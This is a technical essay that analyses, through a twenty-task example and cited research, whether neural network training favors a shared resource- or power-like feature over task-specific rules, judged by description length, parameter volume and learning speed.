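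Trained networks show a similar pattern. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) had networks judge whether handwritten digits were above or below 5. The digit's shape, its color, and a small watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns all went along with the answer. Each cue's description length has a fixed part and a part added by each example, so the total rises in a straight line with the amount of data, and the cue with the shortest description changes where two lines cross. They calculated these crossing points, then trained networks on different amounts of data and checked which cue the networks relied on. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. A larger bank of watermarks delayed the switch to watermarks. Around the switching point the networks blended two cues, although the theory predicts that they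 drop one for the other.

The watermark bank resembles the table in the twenty-task example, as both are arbitrary lists that a learner has to memorize. So the experiment gives some support to the idea that networks put off narrow rules until the data justify them. However, Marty and colleagues measured the fixed cost by training the same kind of network on one cue at a time and adding up how much worse it predicted during training than at the end. A "short" rule in their sense is one that the network learns from few examples. The experiment shows that this cost predicts which cue a network will use, but not that the cost matches the length of any program.

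### When the learner already has the concepts

So far the learner has started from nothing. But a language model that goes into reinforcement learning has already been trained on text about keys, coins and opportunities, so it doesn't need to define them again. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) accounts for this with conditional complexity, K(·|y), which is the length of the shortest program that can read everything the learner already knows, y, from an extra input tape. The length of y itself isn't counted.

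Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use the text of *Hamlet* to show how background knowledge shortens a description. The play can be sent word for word, as a compressed file, as a short command that downloads it, or, to someone who knows where to find a copy, as the phrase "Text of Hamlet". Each version is shorter than the last because it relies more on what the recipient already has. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the more prior knowledge a learner has, the less its predictions depend on the choice of machine, which sets the description language. Once background knowledge is counted, a rule's description length is relative to a particular network, as the argument about power-like features requires.

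Suppose the network's world model contains about a million concepts, all equally easy to refer to. Picking one takes log₂(1,000,000) bits, or about 20. The shared rule refers to one concept, "resources" or "options", so it takes 20 bits. The narrow rules refer to twenty concepts and take 400 bits. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made a similar estimate for pointing at a whole goal. The shared rule's advantage is now 380 bits instead of 61, and an abstract notion of power is no longer penalized for its long definition, because the world model already contains that definition. The figure of a million hardly matters, since with a thousand concepts the rules would take 10 and 200 bits, which is still a ratio of one to twenty.

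This calculation is the most favorable to the power-like feature, and it explains much of the intuition that one concept must be simpler than many. But 400 bits is too many for the narrow rules, because a network playing a maze game doesn't have to search a million concepts to find keys. If the game puts eight kinds of thing on the screen, picking one takes 3 bits, and doing so in twenty tasks takes 60, which is close to the length of the original table.

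The narrow rules can be even shorter. A world model rich enough to contain "options" very probably contains "what this task asks for", and a reference to that also takes about 20 bits. It fits the training data at least as well, and still fits when gaining resources doesn't lead to reward. A reference to "nearly done" takes 20 bits too. So when concepts are equally easy to refer to, description length favors a rule built on one concept over a rule built on twenty, but it doesn't determine which concept. Kokotajlo's objection that resources are only one of countless proxies for reward therefore still holds for every rival that is also a single concept. Only differences in how well these concepts fit the data, or in how readily the network refers to each, could favor one over another.

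### Is "options" one concept?

The figure of 20 bits also assumes that one ready-made concept predicts return in all the tasks. Harris's mazes give reason to doubt this, because POWER changed with the agent's time horizon and its rival's position. Tarsney's proof that no notion of power ranks every pair of options is another reason for doubt. So "options" may be a family of quantities, each with its own time horizon and set of goals.

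If so, the shared rule has to say which member of the family each task needs. Let that take v bits per task. The cost of the shared rule for twenty tasks becomes:

20 + 20v bits

With eight variants to choose from, v is 3 and the shared rule takes 80 bits. That is shorter than narrow rules that take 400 bits, and the shared rule stays shorter until v reaches 19. If the narrow rules take only 60 bits, the shared rule is longer once it has to choose among more than four variants in each task, or even fewer if the instruction names the resource. A network might avoid the extra bits by working out the right variant from the situation, for example by reading the time horizon off a clock on the screen, but then the rule must include instructions for doing so.

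English uses one word, "options", for money in hand, free squares on a board and hours before a deadline, but a network may represent them with quantities that have little in common. The word is some evidence of a shared representation in a language model, since people tend to coin short names for things they often need to mention, and the model learns from what people write. It is weaker evidence for an agent that has only ever seen pixels.

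Description length therefore favors a shared feature when there are many tasks, when nothing in the input shows what each one rewards, and when the learner already has a single concept that predicts return almost as well as the narrow rules do. It favors a power-like feature only if no other single concept gives as short a description. Current training meets the first condition and perhaps the third, but it often fails the second because developers usually tell the agent what the task is.

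### Does training look for short descriptions?

Which description is shorter matters only if training favors short descriptions, and gradient descent doesn't measure description length. The most direct link between training and description length is weight decay, a routine step in training that shrinks every weight slightly at each update.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. The weight norm measures the overall size of a network's weights, for instance as the sum of their squares. Musat proves that the smallest norm with which such a network can compute a function f approaches a fixed multiple of K(f)/log₂ K(f) as f gets more complex, where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. At a fixed precision, every nonzero weight has a minimum size, so a small norm means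 few nonzero weights. Specifying the position of each one takes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the number of weights, so a network with few nonzero weights can be described by a short program. Musat also shows that a function with a short program can be computed by a network with few nonzero weights.

The theorem doesn't cover the twenty-task example. It describes the best possible weights, which training may not find. It concerns ratios for very complex functions, so it allows discrepancies much larger than 61 bits. It also lets the network have any size and wiring, whereas a real network's wiring is fixed. In the network with 400 direct weights, the squared weights add up to 20 for the narrow rules and 400 for the shared rule, so weight decay favors the narrow rules. If the network can instead add up the resources in one intermediate unit and pass the result on, the shared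 rule needs only 21 weights, whose squares can add up to as little as 8.9. Weight decay can therefore favor either the narrow rules or the shared rule, depending on how the developers connected the units.

Ordinary training can fail to find a short description even when the objective rewards one. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) devised a training objective for transformers, the networks behind language models, that directly counts description length. On an algorithmic task, a compact solution that the researchers built by hand scored well on this objective and generalized well, but standard optimizers starting from random weights didn't find it.

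Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started with networks that already computed a perfect solution. Their tasks were formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Training with either of the two usual penalties on large weights, or with no penalty, pushed the networks away from the perfect solutions. An objective based on description length selected those solutions over approximations. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) explains that small weights don't guarantee a short description, because a small weight can carry a lot of information. For example, 0.01374 is smaller than 2 but takes more digits to write. Musat's theorem avoids this problem by fixing the precision in advance. The 2024 paper also finds that description length changes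 too irregularly with the weights to give gradient methods a smooth slope to follow.

These results show that a shorter description can exist, and even score better, without gradient descent reaching it, but they don't rule out a preference for short rules in ordinary training. Ebtekar and colleagues review several signs that networks tend toward short programs, but say that it "remains to be seen" whether the tendency covers all short programs and what it means for practical training methods. Some of the evidence they cite comes from networks with random weights, where a function appears more often if more weight settings compute it.

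## Which takes up more of a network's parameter space?

Measured by parameter volume, a function is simple if many of a network's weight settings compute it, and complex if it needs precisely set weights. This measure needs no separate description language because the network's architecture serves as one. In the twenty-task example, the shared rule takes up more volume than the narrow rules in a network with few units, but less in a very wide one. At either width, nearly all the weight settings that fit the training data compute neither the shared rule nor the narrow ones.

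### Random weights favor simple functions

Each setting of a network's weights produces one function, but many settings can produce the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied how unevenly weight settings are distributed among functions. Their test network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs can combine in 128 ways, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible lists, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

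Some functions came up again and again among the ten billion random networks. If all possible functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The curve that fits the results implies that the most common function accounts for about 1% of all draws and that the probabilities span some 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten their lists of answers. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

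The pattern agrees with a general bound from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f, K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. Each extra unit of complexity divides the upper bound on P(f) by the same factor. A complex function therefore can't be common, but a simple one may still be rare because the formula sets no lower bound.

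The bound also doesn't show that a network is biased, only that any bias would be toward simplicity. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) point this out in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* and prove that a bias exists in one very small case. Their network has a single layer, n yes-or-no inputs and no constant term, and it outputs yes when the weighted sum of the inputs is positive. They show that with random weights, the number of input combinations that produce a yes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The proof keeps the sizes of the weights fixed and varies only their signs. There are 2ⁿ sign patterns, all equally likely, and each gives a different number of yes outputs. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs no therefore has a probability of 1/128, although it is only one of a great many functions.

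A bias toward simple functions may not be enough to make a random draw simple, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found that in an ordinary network the probability of each function falls with K about as fast as the number of functions grows, so the two effects cancel and a random draw is about as likely to be simple as complex. They then weakened the bias in a ten-layer network by increasing the spread of its random weights. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but nearly every draw was complex. After training on half of the 128 answers, the network with the weaker bias also did much worse on the other half when the target was simple.

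The same arithmetic applies to a power-like feature. It could take up more parameter volume than any single rival and still be an unlikely outcome, because there are so many rivals. This is Kokotajlo's objection about countless proxies in a form that allows a calculation.

### From volume to bits

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, convert volume into description length. In their two-part code, the cost of naming a function is:

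code length = log₂(total volume / volume that computes the function to within ε)

A function that fills an eighth of the space takes 3 bits to specify. Functions that fill more of the space get shorter codes because their weights can be stated less precisely. Parameter volume is therefore a kind of description length, with the network as the description language.

The volume shrinks as the tolerance ε gets smaller, and the learning coefficient λ gives the rate:

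volume ≈ c × ε^λ

Some functions also have an extra factor that changes more slowly, as a power of log(1/ε). Suppose a single weight has to equal 1, and ε is the squared error you will accept. The weight can then lie anywhere within √ε of 1, so the volume is proportional to √ε and λ is 1/2. Adding a second weight that also has to take an exact value raises λ to 1, but adding one that has no effect on the output leaves λ at 1/2. In general, λ is at most half the number of weights, and is lower when the network has many ways to compute the same thing. Combining the two formulas gives a code length of about λ log₂(1/ε) bits plus a constant, so a tolerance 100 times stricter adds about 6.6λ bits.

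Urdshals and colleagues tested the link on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At many stages of training, they measured how few distinct values they could round each model's weights to before its loss rose by 0.5, and compared the results with estimates of λ. Models with a higher λ needed finer rounding, and over much of training the points lay close to a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98, though the fit left out some stages. Compressing the models by replacing large grids of weights with products of smaller ones mostly gave the same trend, but the curve for the largest model flattened late in training.

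Both quantities rise during training, which alone may explain some of the agreement. A bigger problem is that the estimates of λ were in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues themselves list as unrealistic for networks with millions or billions of weights.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use a different method. They start from a trained network, pick random directions in weight space, and measure how far they can go in each direction before the network's behavior changes noticeably. For a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, they found that the volume shrinks with an exponent of half the number of weights, or about 15 million, which is more than ten thousand times the estimates by Urdshals and colleagues. They suggest that the gap may come from their stricter test, which requires the network to keep behaving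 as it did, not just to keep its loss low. Another possible reason is their assumption that the random weights follow a bell curve.

They estimate the chance of drawing that model at random as one in 10^360,000,000, which is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight. A computer usually stores a weight in 32 bits or fewer, so a plain copy of the file would be a shorter description than the one this volume implies. They say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are.

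So nobody can currently say how much absolute volume a power-like feature takes up in a large agent. Urdshals and colleagues add that their framework doesn't yet explain what models gain from reinforcement learning, the kind of training at issue here. In a small enough network, however, λ can be calculated exactly.

### Scoring the twenty tasks

Suppose a network has twenty inputs (one for each resource), a layer of H hidden units, and twenty outputs (one for each task). Each hidden unit is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. The network's prediction in task k is output k. Together, the two layers produce the 400 weights from before, including the 380 cross-weights.

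The shared rule needs only one hidden unit, which adds up all the resources and passes the total to every output. The narrow rules need at least twenty, because the network has to pass on each of the twenty amounts separately. The rank r is the smallest number of hidden units needed, so r is 1 for the shared rule and 20 for the narrow rules.

Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out the learning coefficient of this kind of network in 2005, and *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) confirms that their result covers every combination of inputs, outputs, width and rank. With twenty inputs and twenty outputs, and writing s for H + r, it comes to:

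λ = s(80 − s)/8 when s is even and at most 40

λ = (s(80 − s) + 1)/8 when s is odd and below 40

λ = 200 when s is above 40

The general formula behind these also gives 6 for a network with three inputs, four outputs, three hidden units and rank 3, which matches a worked example in *Learning under Singularity* (2024).

| Hidden units | λ for the shared rule | λ for the narrow rules |
|---|---|---|
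| 1 | 19.5 | can't compute them |
| 10 | 95 | can't compute them |
| 20 | 155 | 200 |
| 30 | 190 | 200 |
| 38 or more | 200 | 200 |

These coefficients describe how precisely the weights must be set to reproduce the whole rule, cross-weights included, when all twenty resources can vary. With twenty hidden units, the shared rule's coefficient is 45 lower than that of the narrow rules. At a tolerance of 0.01, and ignoring the constants c, the shared rule takes up about 10⁹⁰ times as much volume, an advantage of about 300 bits. The programming language also favors the shared rule, but by only 61 bits.

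Of the shared rule's coefficient of 155, 19.5 comes from the unit that adds up resources. The other 135.5 comes from keeping nineteen unneeded units from affecting the result. A network can turn off a unit by setting either its incoming or its outgoing weights to zero. The other set can then take any value, which gives the shared rule its extra volume. As the layer gets wider, it becomes easier for the unneeded units to cancel one another out than for each to be turned off. Eventually the only requirement is that all 400 combined weights be right. Each adds 1/2 to λ, so λ is 200 for any rule.

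When the coefficients are equal, the constants determine which rules take up more volume. In a very wide layer, each of the 400 combined weights is a sum of many small random products, so the weights behave like independent draws from a bell curve centered on zero. If its standard deviation is 1, a cross-weight is e^(1/2), or about 1.65, times as likely to be near 0 as near 1. The narrow rules need all 380 cross-weights to be near 0, while the shared rule needs them near 1, so the narrow rules have 1.65³⁸⁰ times the volume, which is more than 10⁸², or an advantage of 274 bits. If the standard deviation is 2, the narrow rules still have the advantage, but it drops to 69 bits.

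Width alone can therefore reverse the ranking. Language models have thousands of units in each layer, far more than the number of environments most developers train them in, which suggests that the wide case is closer to practice. But the models also use those units for other things, so no one knows how many are spare.

An accuracy gap can also reverse the ranking, as it did for the 61-bit advantage. For a network with two separate solutions, Urdshals and colleagues compare n × loss + λ log n, where n is the number of observations. If λ were 155 for the first solution and 200 for the second, and the first had a loss 0.001 bits per observation higher, the second would have the lower total after about 890,000 observations, compared with 61,000 for the 61-bit advantage.

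A network can fit the training data without computing either the shared rule or the narrow ones, because training constrains only the 20 weights that connect each task to its own resource. Each of these 20 constraints adds 1/2 to the coefficient, so the set of all networks that fit the data has a coefficient of only 10, whatever the width. With 20 hidden units and a tolerance of 0.01, only about one in 10²⁹⁰ of those networks is close to the shared rule, and about one in 10³⁸⁰ is close to the narrow rules. The shared rule therefore takes up far more parameter space than the narrow rules, but nearly all of the space belongs to networks that are close to neither and have a jumble of weights connecting tasks to other tasks' resources.

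### When another task's resource counts as bad

A typical jumble has as many negative cross-weights as positive ones. To see why, write aₖ for the list of weights that carry resource k into the hidden units, and bₖ for the list of weights that carry the hidden units to output k. The combined weight from resource j to task k is then:

wₖⱼ = bₖ · aⱼ

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. A network fits the training data perfectly when bₖ · aₖ = 1 in all twenty tasks.

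Suppose we reverse the sign of every number in aₖ and bₖ for one task k in any network that fits. The two minus signs cancel, so bₖ · aₖ is still 1 and the network still fits, but every cross-weight between task k and another task changes sign. If random weights are as likely to be positive as negative, the new network is exactly as probable as the old one. Every perfect fit therefore has an equally probable counterpart in which task k's cross-weights have the opposite sign, so each cross-weight averages zero over all perfect fits, whatever the network's width.

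Averaging the predictions of all the networks that fit the data gives exactly the narrow rules, even though hardly any of those networks computes them.

A single hidden unit is a more surprising case, because the network must use one shared quantity in every task. Suppose the weights for keys are a = 1 and b = 1, and those for coins are a = −1 and b = −1. Each pair multiplies to 1, so the network predicts perfectly in both the maze and the trading game. But if the maze contains 4 keys and 5 coins, the hidden unit computes 4 − 5 = −1, and the network predicts a return of −1. The shared rule would predict 9, and the narrow rule 4.

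With twenty resources, all the cross-weights are positive only if all twenty pairs have the same sign, which happens in 2 of the 2²⁰ sign patterns, or one in 524,288. So a network can predict return in all twenty tasks from one internal quantity even if that quantity is nothing like power, since about half the resources typically lower it. Anyone arguing that training favors a single shared feature would still have to explain why all the signs agree.

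If the one hidden unit is a ReLU and amounts of resources are never negative, every cross-weight has to be positive. Most modern networks use units that pass on only part of their input, and the simplest of these is the ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the incoming weight for coins were negative, the unit would output zero whenever the agent had only coins, so the network couldn't predict return in the trading game. All twenty incoming weights must therefore be positive, and then so must the twenty outgoing ones. As a result, coins can only raise the prediction in the maze.

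Their sizes can still vary, though. The value of a coin in the maze is the incoming weight for coins divided by the one for keys. If that ratio is 2, a coin in the maze counts as much as two keys, while a key in the trading game counts as half a coin. The exact shared rule follows only if all tasks also use the same outgoing weight, because then the incoming weights must be equal.

With two or more ReLUs, the guarantee no longer holds. One unit can be enough for the trading game, so the weight from coins to another unit can be negative. This would not show up in training, because the second unit outputs zero whenever the agent has only coins.

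Some of the tilt toward positive values survives even in a very wide layer, however. Suppose the incoming weights are random draws from a bell curve, and write a⁺ for a draw with negative values replaced by zero. Averaged over all networks that fit the training data, the value of a coin in a maze where the agent has no keys is:

(average of a⁺)² / average of (a⁺)² = (1/2π) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

The numerator reflects how strongly a random unit responds to both resources, and the denominator how strongly it responds to one. Without the ReLU, the draws themselves would average to zero, which gives the earlier result. When the agent has keys, coins add less, because some units that respond to keys have negative weights for coins. For 4 keys and 5 coins, the average prediction is about 4.5. So parameter volume in a wide ReLU network favors treating other tasks' resources as good, but 4.5 is much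 closer to the narrow rule's 4 than to the shared rule's 9.

### Does training follow volume?

Gradient descent starts from one random setting of the weights and adjusts it step by step, rather than repeatedly drawing weights at random, so a function with a large volume might still be hard to reach. Valle Pérez and colleagues dealt with this by assuming, informally, that training picks more or less evenly from all the weight settings that fit the data. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues turned the idea into what they called the volume hypothesis, the view that networks do well on new data mainly because good solutions fill much more of the space than bad ones, and that the training method matters only a little.

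Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, tested this by drawing networks at random and keeping only those that correctly classified 16 training images of handwritten zeros and sevens. These networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images. Networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training on small random batches of examples, reached 96.3% with standard starting weights but 83.6% with the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used. The lower figure, close to that of the random networks, seemed to confirm the hypothesis, but Peleg and Hein found that Chiang and colleagues' starting weights were so large that training nearly stopped as soon as the network fit the images.

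Good solutions must therefore take up only a small part of the space in that experiment, yet SGD finds them. Widening the networks improved the ones trained by SGD but not the random ones, while deepening them hurt both about equally. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the effect of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture.

Brute force works only with very few images, because random networks that fit even a few dozen are too rare to find. The Wang-Landau method, from physics, gets around this by taking a random walk through the weight settings and steering away from accuracy levels it has already visited often, so that it reaches the rare ones too. The amount of steering needed shows how common each level is. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the method to a small network that had to tell two spirals apart, and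 found that among the networks that fit, those with the most volume were very accurate on new points.

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to several tasks and to networks with up to a million parameters. According to the published version (2026), typical high-volume networks generally did better on new data than the ones SGD found, and the advantage was larger in narrower networks.

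These results seem to contradict Peleg and Hein's. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference, since Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 images and Yang and colleagues many more. They used a version of the Wang-Landau method on networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and varied the number of training images. For their base model, with about 76,000 weights, the accuracies on new handwritten digits were:

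| Training images | Random sampling | SGD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |

With few training images, the networks that fit them vary a lot in quality, and SGD finds unusually good ones. More images rule out more of the bad networks, until a typical one that fits is nearly as good as one SGD finds. The trend isn't perfectly regular. On pictures of clothing, the base model's gap fell from 24.6 to 7.3 points, then rose to 8.4. Gradient descent using all the examples at every step also kept more of its advantage on the digits, with a gap that fell from 30.2 to 13.5 points. Pakman and colleagues also acknowledge that networks with two-valued weights are fairly different from those used in practice.

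Even a gap of zero would show only that the two methods produce equally accurate networks, which may still compute different functions. Mingard and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in the seven-input setting, where they could examine the functions themselves. A prediction based on random sampling reproduced the main trends in how complex the learned functions were, across several targets and amounts of data. They say the match holds to first order, and think much of the recent progress in large models probably comes from biases of the training method beyond the initial preference for simplicity.

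The twenty-task example is a harder test of the volume hypothesis than any of these experiments. In all of them, the new data resembled the training data, so adding examples gradually ruled out the bad solutions. But another million mazes without coins wouldn't help rule out solutions that handle coins badly. The network is in effect always short of data about cross-weights, and Pakman and colleagues found that the training method matters most when data is scarce.

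Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several versions of the hypothesis. They think the strong version, in which training samples fairly from all weight settings according to how well they fit, is probably false for real networks. They endorse a weaker version, in which volume determines which basin a network ends up in but not where it settles inside that basin. A basin is a region of weight space from which training leads to the same set of good solutions. Their evidence for the weaker version includes an image classifier that they "poisoned" by training it to fail on a separate set of images while still doing well on its ordinary training images. By the end of training, the poisoned network had less volume around it than a normal one, as the hypothesis predicts. For much of training, however, it had more, and this changed only when its performance on new images began to deteriorate badly.

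The weaker version gives no prediction for the twenty tasks. In the linear network with two or more hidden units, all the perfect fits are connected, so any of them can be changed gradually into any other without losing accuracy. With twenty or more hidden units, these fits include both the shared rule and the narrow rules. Choosing between them therefore means choosing a place within one basin, where Scherlis and Belrose found that gradient descent does not follow volume. In a simple bowl-shaped example, they show that gradient descent quickly settles the directions in which the loss is steep, while the flat directions stay close to their starting values. A cross-weight that never affects the loss is a completely flat direction.

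The choice of optimizer may weaken the connection further. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this partly undoes the advantage volume gives simple functions, which would explain why networks trained with Adam often do worse on new data than those trained with plain SGD. Gradient descent can also get stuck in regions with little volume. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data, and *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the early phase to a liquid that cools too fast to form a crystal. The weights settle into a solution that works only on the training examples, although better solutions take up far more of the space.

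So the large volume around the shared rule gives little reason to expect a linear network with twenty hidden units to learn that rule. Where the network ends up on that surface depends on its starting weights and on which weights gradient descent moves first.

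## Which is learned faster?

Gradient descent changes some weights much sooner than others, so a rule could win simply by being the first to fit the data. In a version of the twenty-task example where the tasks overlap a little, a linear network learns to value the total of all resources almost three times sooner than it learns which resource matters most in which task. When the tasks don't overlap, the shared rule usually gets no such head start. Even where it does, later learning may overtake it. (Speed here means speed of training. How long a trained network takes to compute an answer is a separate matter.)

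### Strong patterns come first

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out how a linear network with two layers of weights learns. In one example, the network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The data contain several patterns, each linking a group of items to a group of properties. A broad pattern separates animals from plants, and a finer one separates birds from fish. Each pattern has a strength s, which measures how strongly its items and properties go together across the dataset.

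A chain of just two weights is enough to show why strength matters. Let a be the weight into a hidden unit and b the weight out of it, so that the network multiplies its input by ab, and suppose the correct multiplier is s. Gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

rate of change of a = b × (s − ab)/τ

rate of change of b = a × (s − ab)/τ

Here τ sets the time scale. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so if both start near zero, very little happens at first. While ab is still small, the weights grow exponentially at rate s/τ, and a pattern that is twice as strong grows at twice the rate. If the product ab starts at a small value ε, it comes within ε of s after:

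time ≈ (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the strength. The network goes through long periods of little progress broken by sudden improvements, and it learns broad distinctions before fine ones. The result assumes small starting weights and uncorrelated inputs.

A network with only one layer of weights learns strong and weak patterns at nearly the same time, because its learning time is τ ln(s/ε).

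### When each resource appears only in its own task

In the original twenty-task example, only keys vary in the maze and only coins vary in the trading game. Take the earlier linear network with twenty inputs, H hidden units and an output for each task. An example from task k involves only aₖ and bₖ, the lists of weights from resource k into the hidden units and from there to output k. They change as follows, apart from a constant:

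rate of change of aₖ = (1 − bₖ · aₖ) × bₖ

rate of change of bₖ = (1 − bₖ · aₖ) × aₖ

No other task's weights appear in these equations, so learning about keys neither helps nor hinders learning about coins. All twenty tasks are also equally strong, so the network learns them at about the same time, and there is no early stage in which it has only a shared feature.

The cross-weights still have to end up somewhere. Adding the two equations shows that the sum aₖ + bₖ grows without changing direction, and subtracting them shows that the difference aₖ − bₖ shrinks. Learning stops when bₖ · aₖ reaches 1. If the weights started small, the two lists are by then almost identical, and each has length 1. Call this common list uₖ. It points in the direction of the starting sum, which was random. The cross-weight from resource j to task k is then:

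wₖⱼ = bₖ · aⱼ ≈ uₖ · uⱼ

Two random directions in a space of H dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, so this product averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√H, which is about 0.22 for 20 hidden units and 0.05 for 400. In the maze with 4 keys and 5 coins, the 20-unit network would typically predict about 5.1 or 2.9, and the 400-unit network 4.25 or 3.75. These predictions are all much closer to the narrow rule's 4 than to the shared rule's 9. The product's sign is random because, as with parameter volume, reversing a task's weights changes nothing in training.

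*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) suggests that training in finite steps on random batches can erase some of the starting weights' influence on a network. That can't happen in this small network, because each ordinary step of gradient descent lengthens the vector aₖ + bₖ without changing its direction. The cross-weights therefore still depend on the random starting weights, however long training lasts.

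ReLUs tilt the result toward positive values, as they did with parameter volume, because the units that survive training in the maze develop positive outgoing weights. When the maze and the trading game happen to use the same unit, coins therefore raise the prediction in the maze. Suppose the layer is very wide and both sets of weights start small, with the same spread. Let p be the sum of a unit's incoming and outgoing starting weights if both that sum and the incoming weight are positive, and zero otherwise. The average cross-weight is then:

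(average of p)² / average of p² ≈ 0.26

With 4 keys and 5 coins, this network predicts about 5.3, higher than the 4.5 from parameter volume but still closer to the narrow rule.

A more drastic change is to give all the tasks a single output, as a critic often has. If the network is linear, the task label can only add a constant to the prediction, so it can't make the value of a coin depend on the task. To fit the trading game, the network must then count a coin as 1 everywhere, including in the maze, so it has to follow the shared rule. It would do so even if it detected keys, coins and the rest separately and had no general concept of resources. A network with ReLUs could learn to ignore coins in the maze, but adding up everything already predicts every return perfectly, so there is no error left that learning this exception would reduce.

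### When the tasks overlap a little

Now let all twenty resources vary independently in every task, by the same amount around their averages. Each task mostly rewards its own resource, but every resource helps a little:

return in task k = xₖ + 0.1 × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀)

Each x here is measured from its average. Coins have some value in the maze, perhaps because players can trade them for keys at a poor rate.

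If every resource goes up by 1, the return in every task goes up by 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 3. The pattern "more of everything" therefore has strength 3. If keys go up by 1 and coins go down by 1, the total stays the same. The return goes up by 1 in the maze, goes down by 1 in the trading game and doesn't change anywhere else, so this pattern has strength 1. The same is true of every change that leaves the total alone, and there are 19 independent changes of that kind. (Each task supplies only a twentieth of the data, but this slows all the patterns equally.)

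With a starting value of 0.001, the formula gives a learning time of 2.7τ for the shared pattern and 6.9τ for the other nineteen. The shared pattern arrives 2.6 times sooner, and the ratio approaches 3 as the starting weights get smaller. Training passes through three stages:

| Stage | Weight on the task's own resource | Cross-weight | Variance in return explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0% |
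| Shared pattern learned | 0.15 | 0.15 | 32% |
| All patterns learned | 1.1 | 0.1 | 100% |

In the middle stage, the network has a power-like feature and almost nothing else. It values keys and coins equally in the maze, because the strength of 3 is spread evenly over twenty resources. It undervalues keys by a factor of about seven and overvalues coins by 50%. The cross-weight then falls from 0.15 to 0.1 as the network learns what is special about each task. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli describe the same rise and fall in their network, which predicts more and more strongly that salmon can fly before it learns that they can't.

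The head start grows with the number of tasks. If every resource counts for c in every task, and a task's own resource counts for an additional 1, the shared pattern in N tasks has strength 1 + Nc. With 100 tasks and c still at 0.1, that is 11, so a faint regularity that holds in every task can be learned long before a much larger effect that holds in only one. With 20 tasks and c at 0.01, the strength is only 1.2, which is hardly a head start. If other tasks' resources are slightly harmful, with c at −0.04 and still 20 tasks, the strength drops to 0.2 and the shared pattern is learned last.

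This is a better argument for a power-like feature than the claim that one thing is simpler than many. With it, we can tell when to expect the feature, and it requires only a small overlap between tasks. However, the tasks could overlap in other ways. If being close to the goal predicts return more strongly than having resources does, a "nearly done" feature is learned first.

### The order depends on the network and the optimizer

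Real networks aren't linear, but many of them also learn in stages. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers a general explanation. A saddle is a point in weight space where the loss is almost flat but still falls in some directions. A network can stay near a saddle for a while, behaving like a narrower network with only a few working units. It then moves away, starts using one or a few more units, and slows down again near another saddle. In this account, "simple" means needing few units, which may be hidden neurons or a transformer's attention heads.

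Units can start working one after another for two reasons. In linear networks, this happens when some patterns are stronger than others, as in the overlapping tasks. When all the patterns are equally strong, as in the separate tasks, all the units start working at once. In simplified attention layers, units with slightly larger starting weights grow faster than the rest. These layers therefore learn in stages even when all the patterns are equally strong, and which head learns first depends on chance.

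The stages become less distinct as the starting weights get larger. They may also be missing in networks with certain kinds of hidden unit, or where a single unit is enough for the task, as in a linear network with one output. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyzes how training leaves the first saddle. On the best way out, the strongest pattern in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other. This guarantees a factor of 2 in the sixteenth layer, a fairly mild preference for starting with one pattern.

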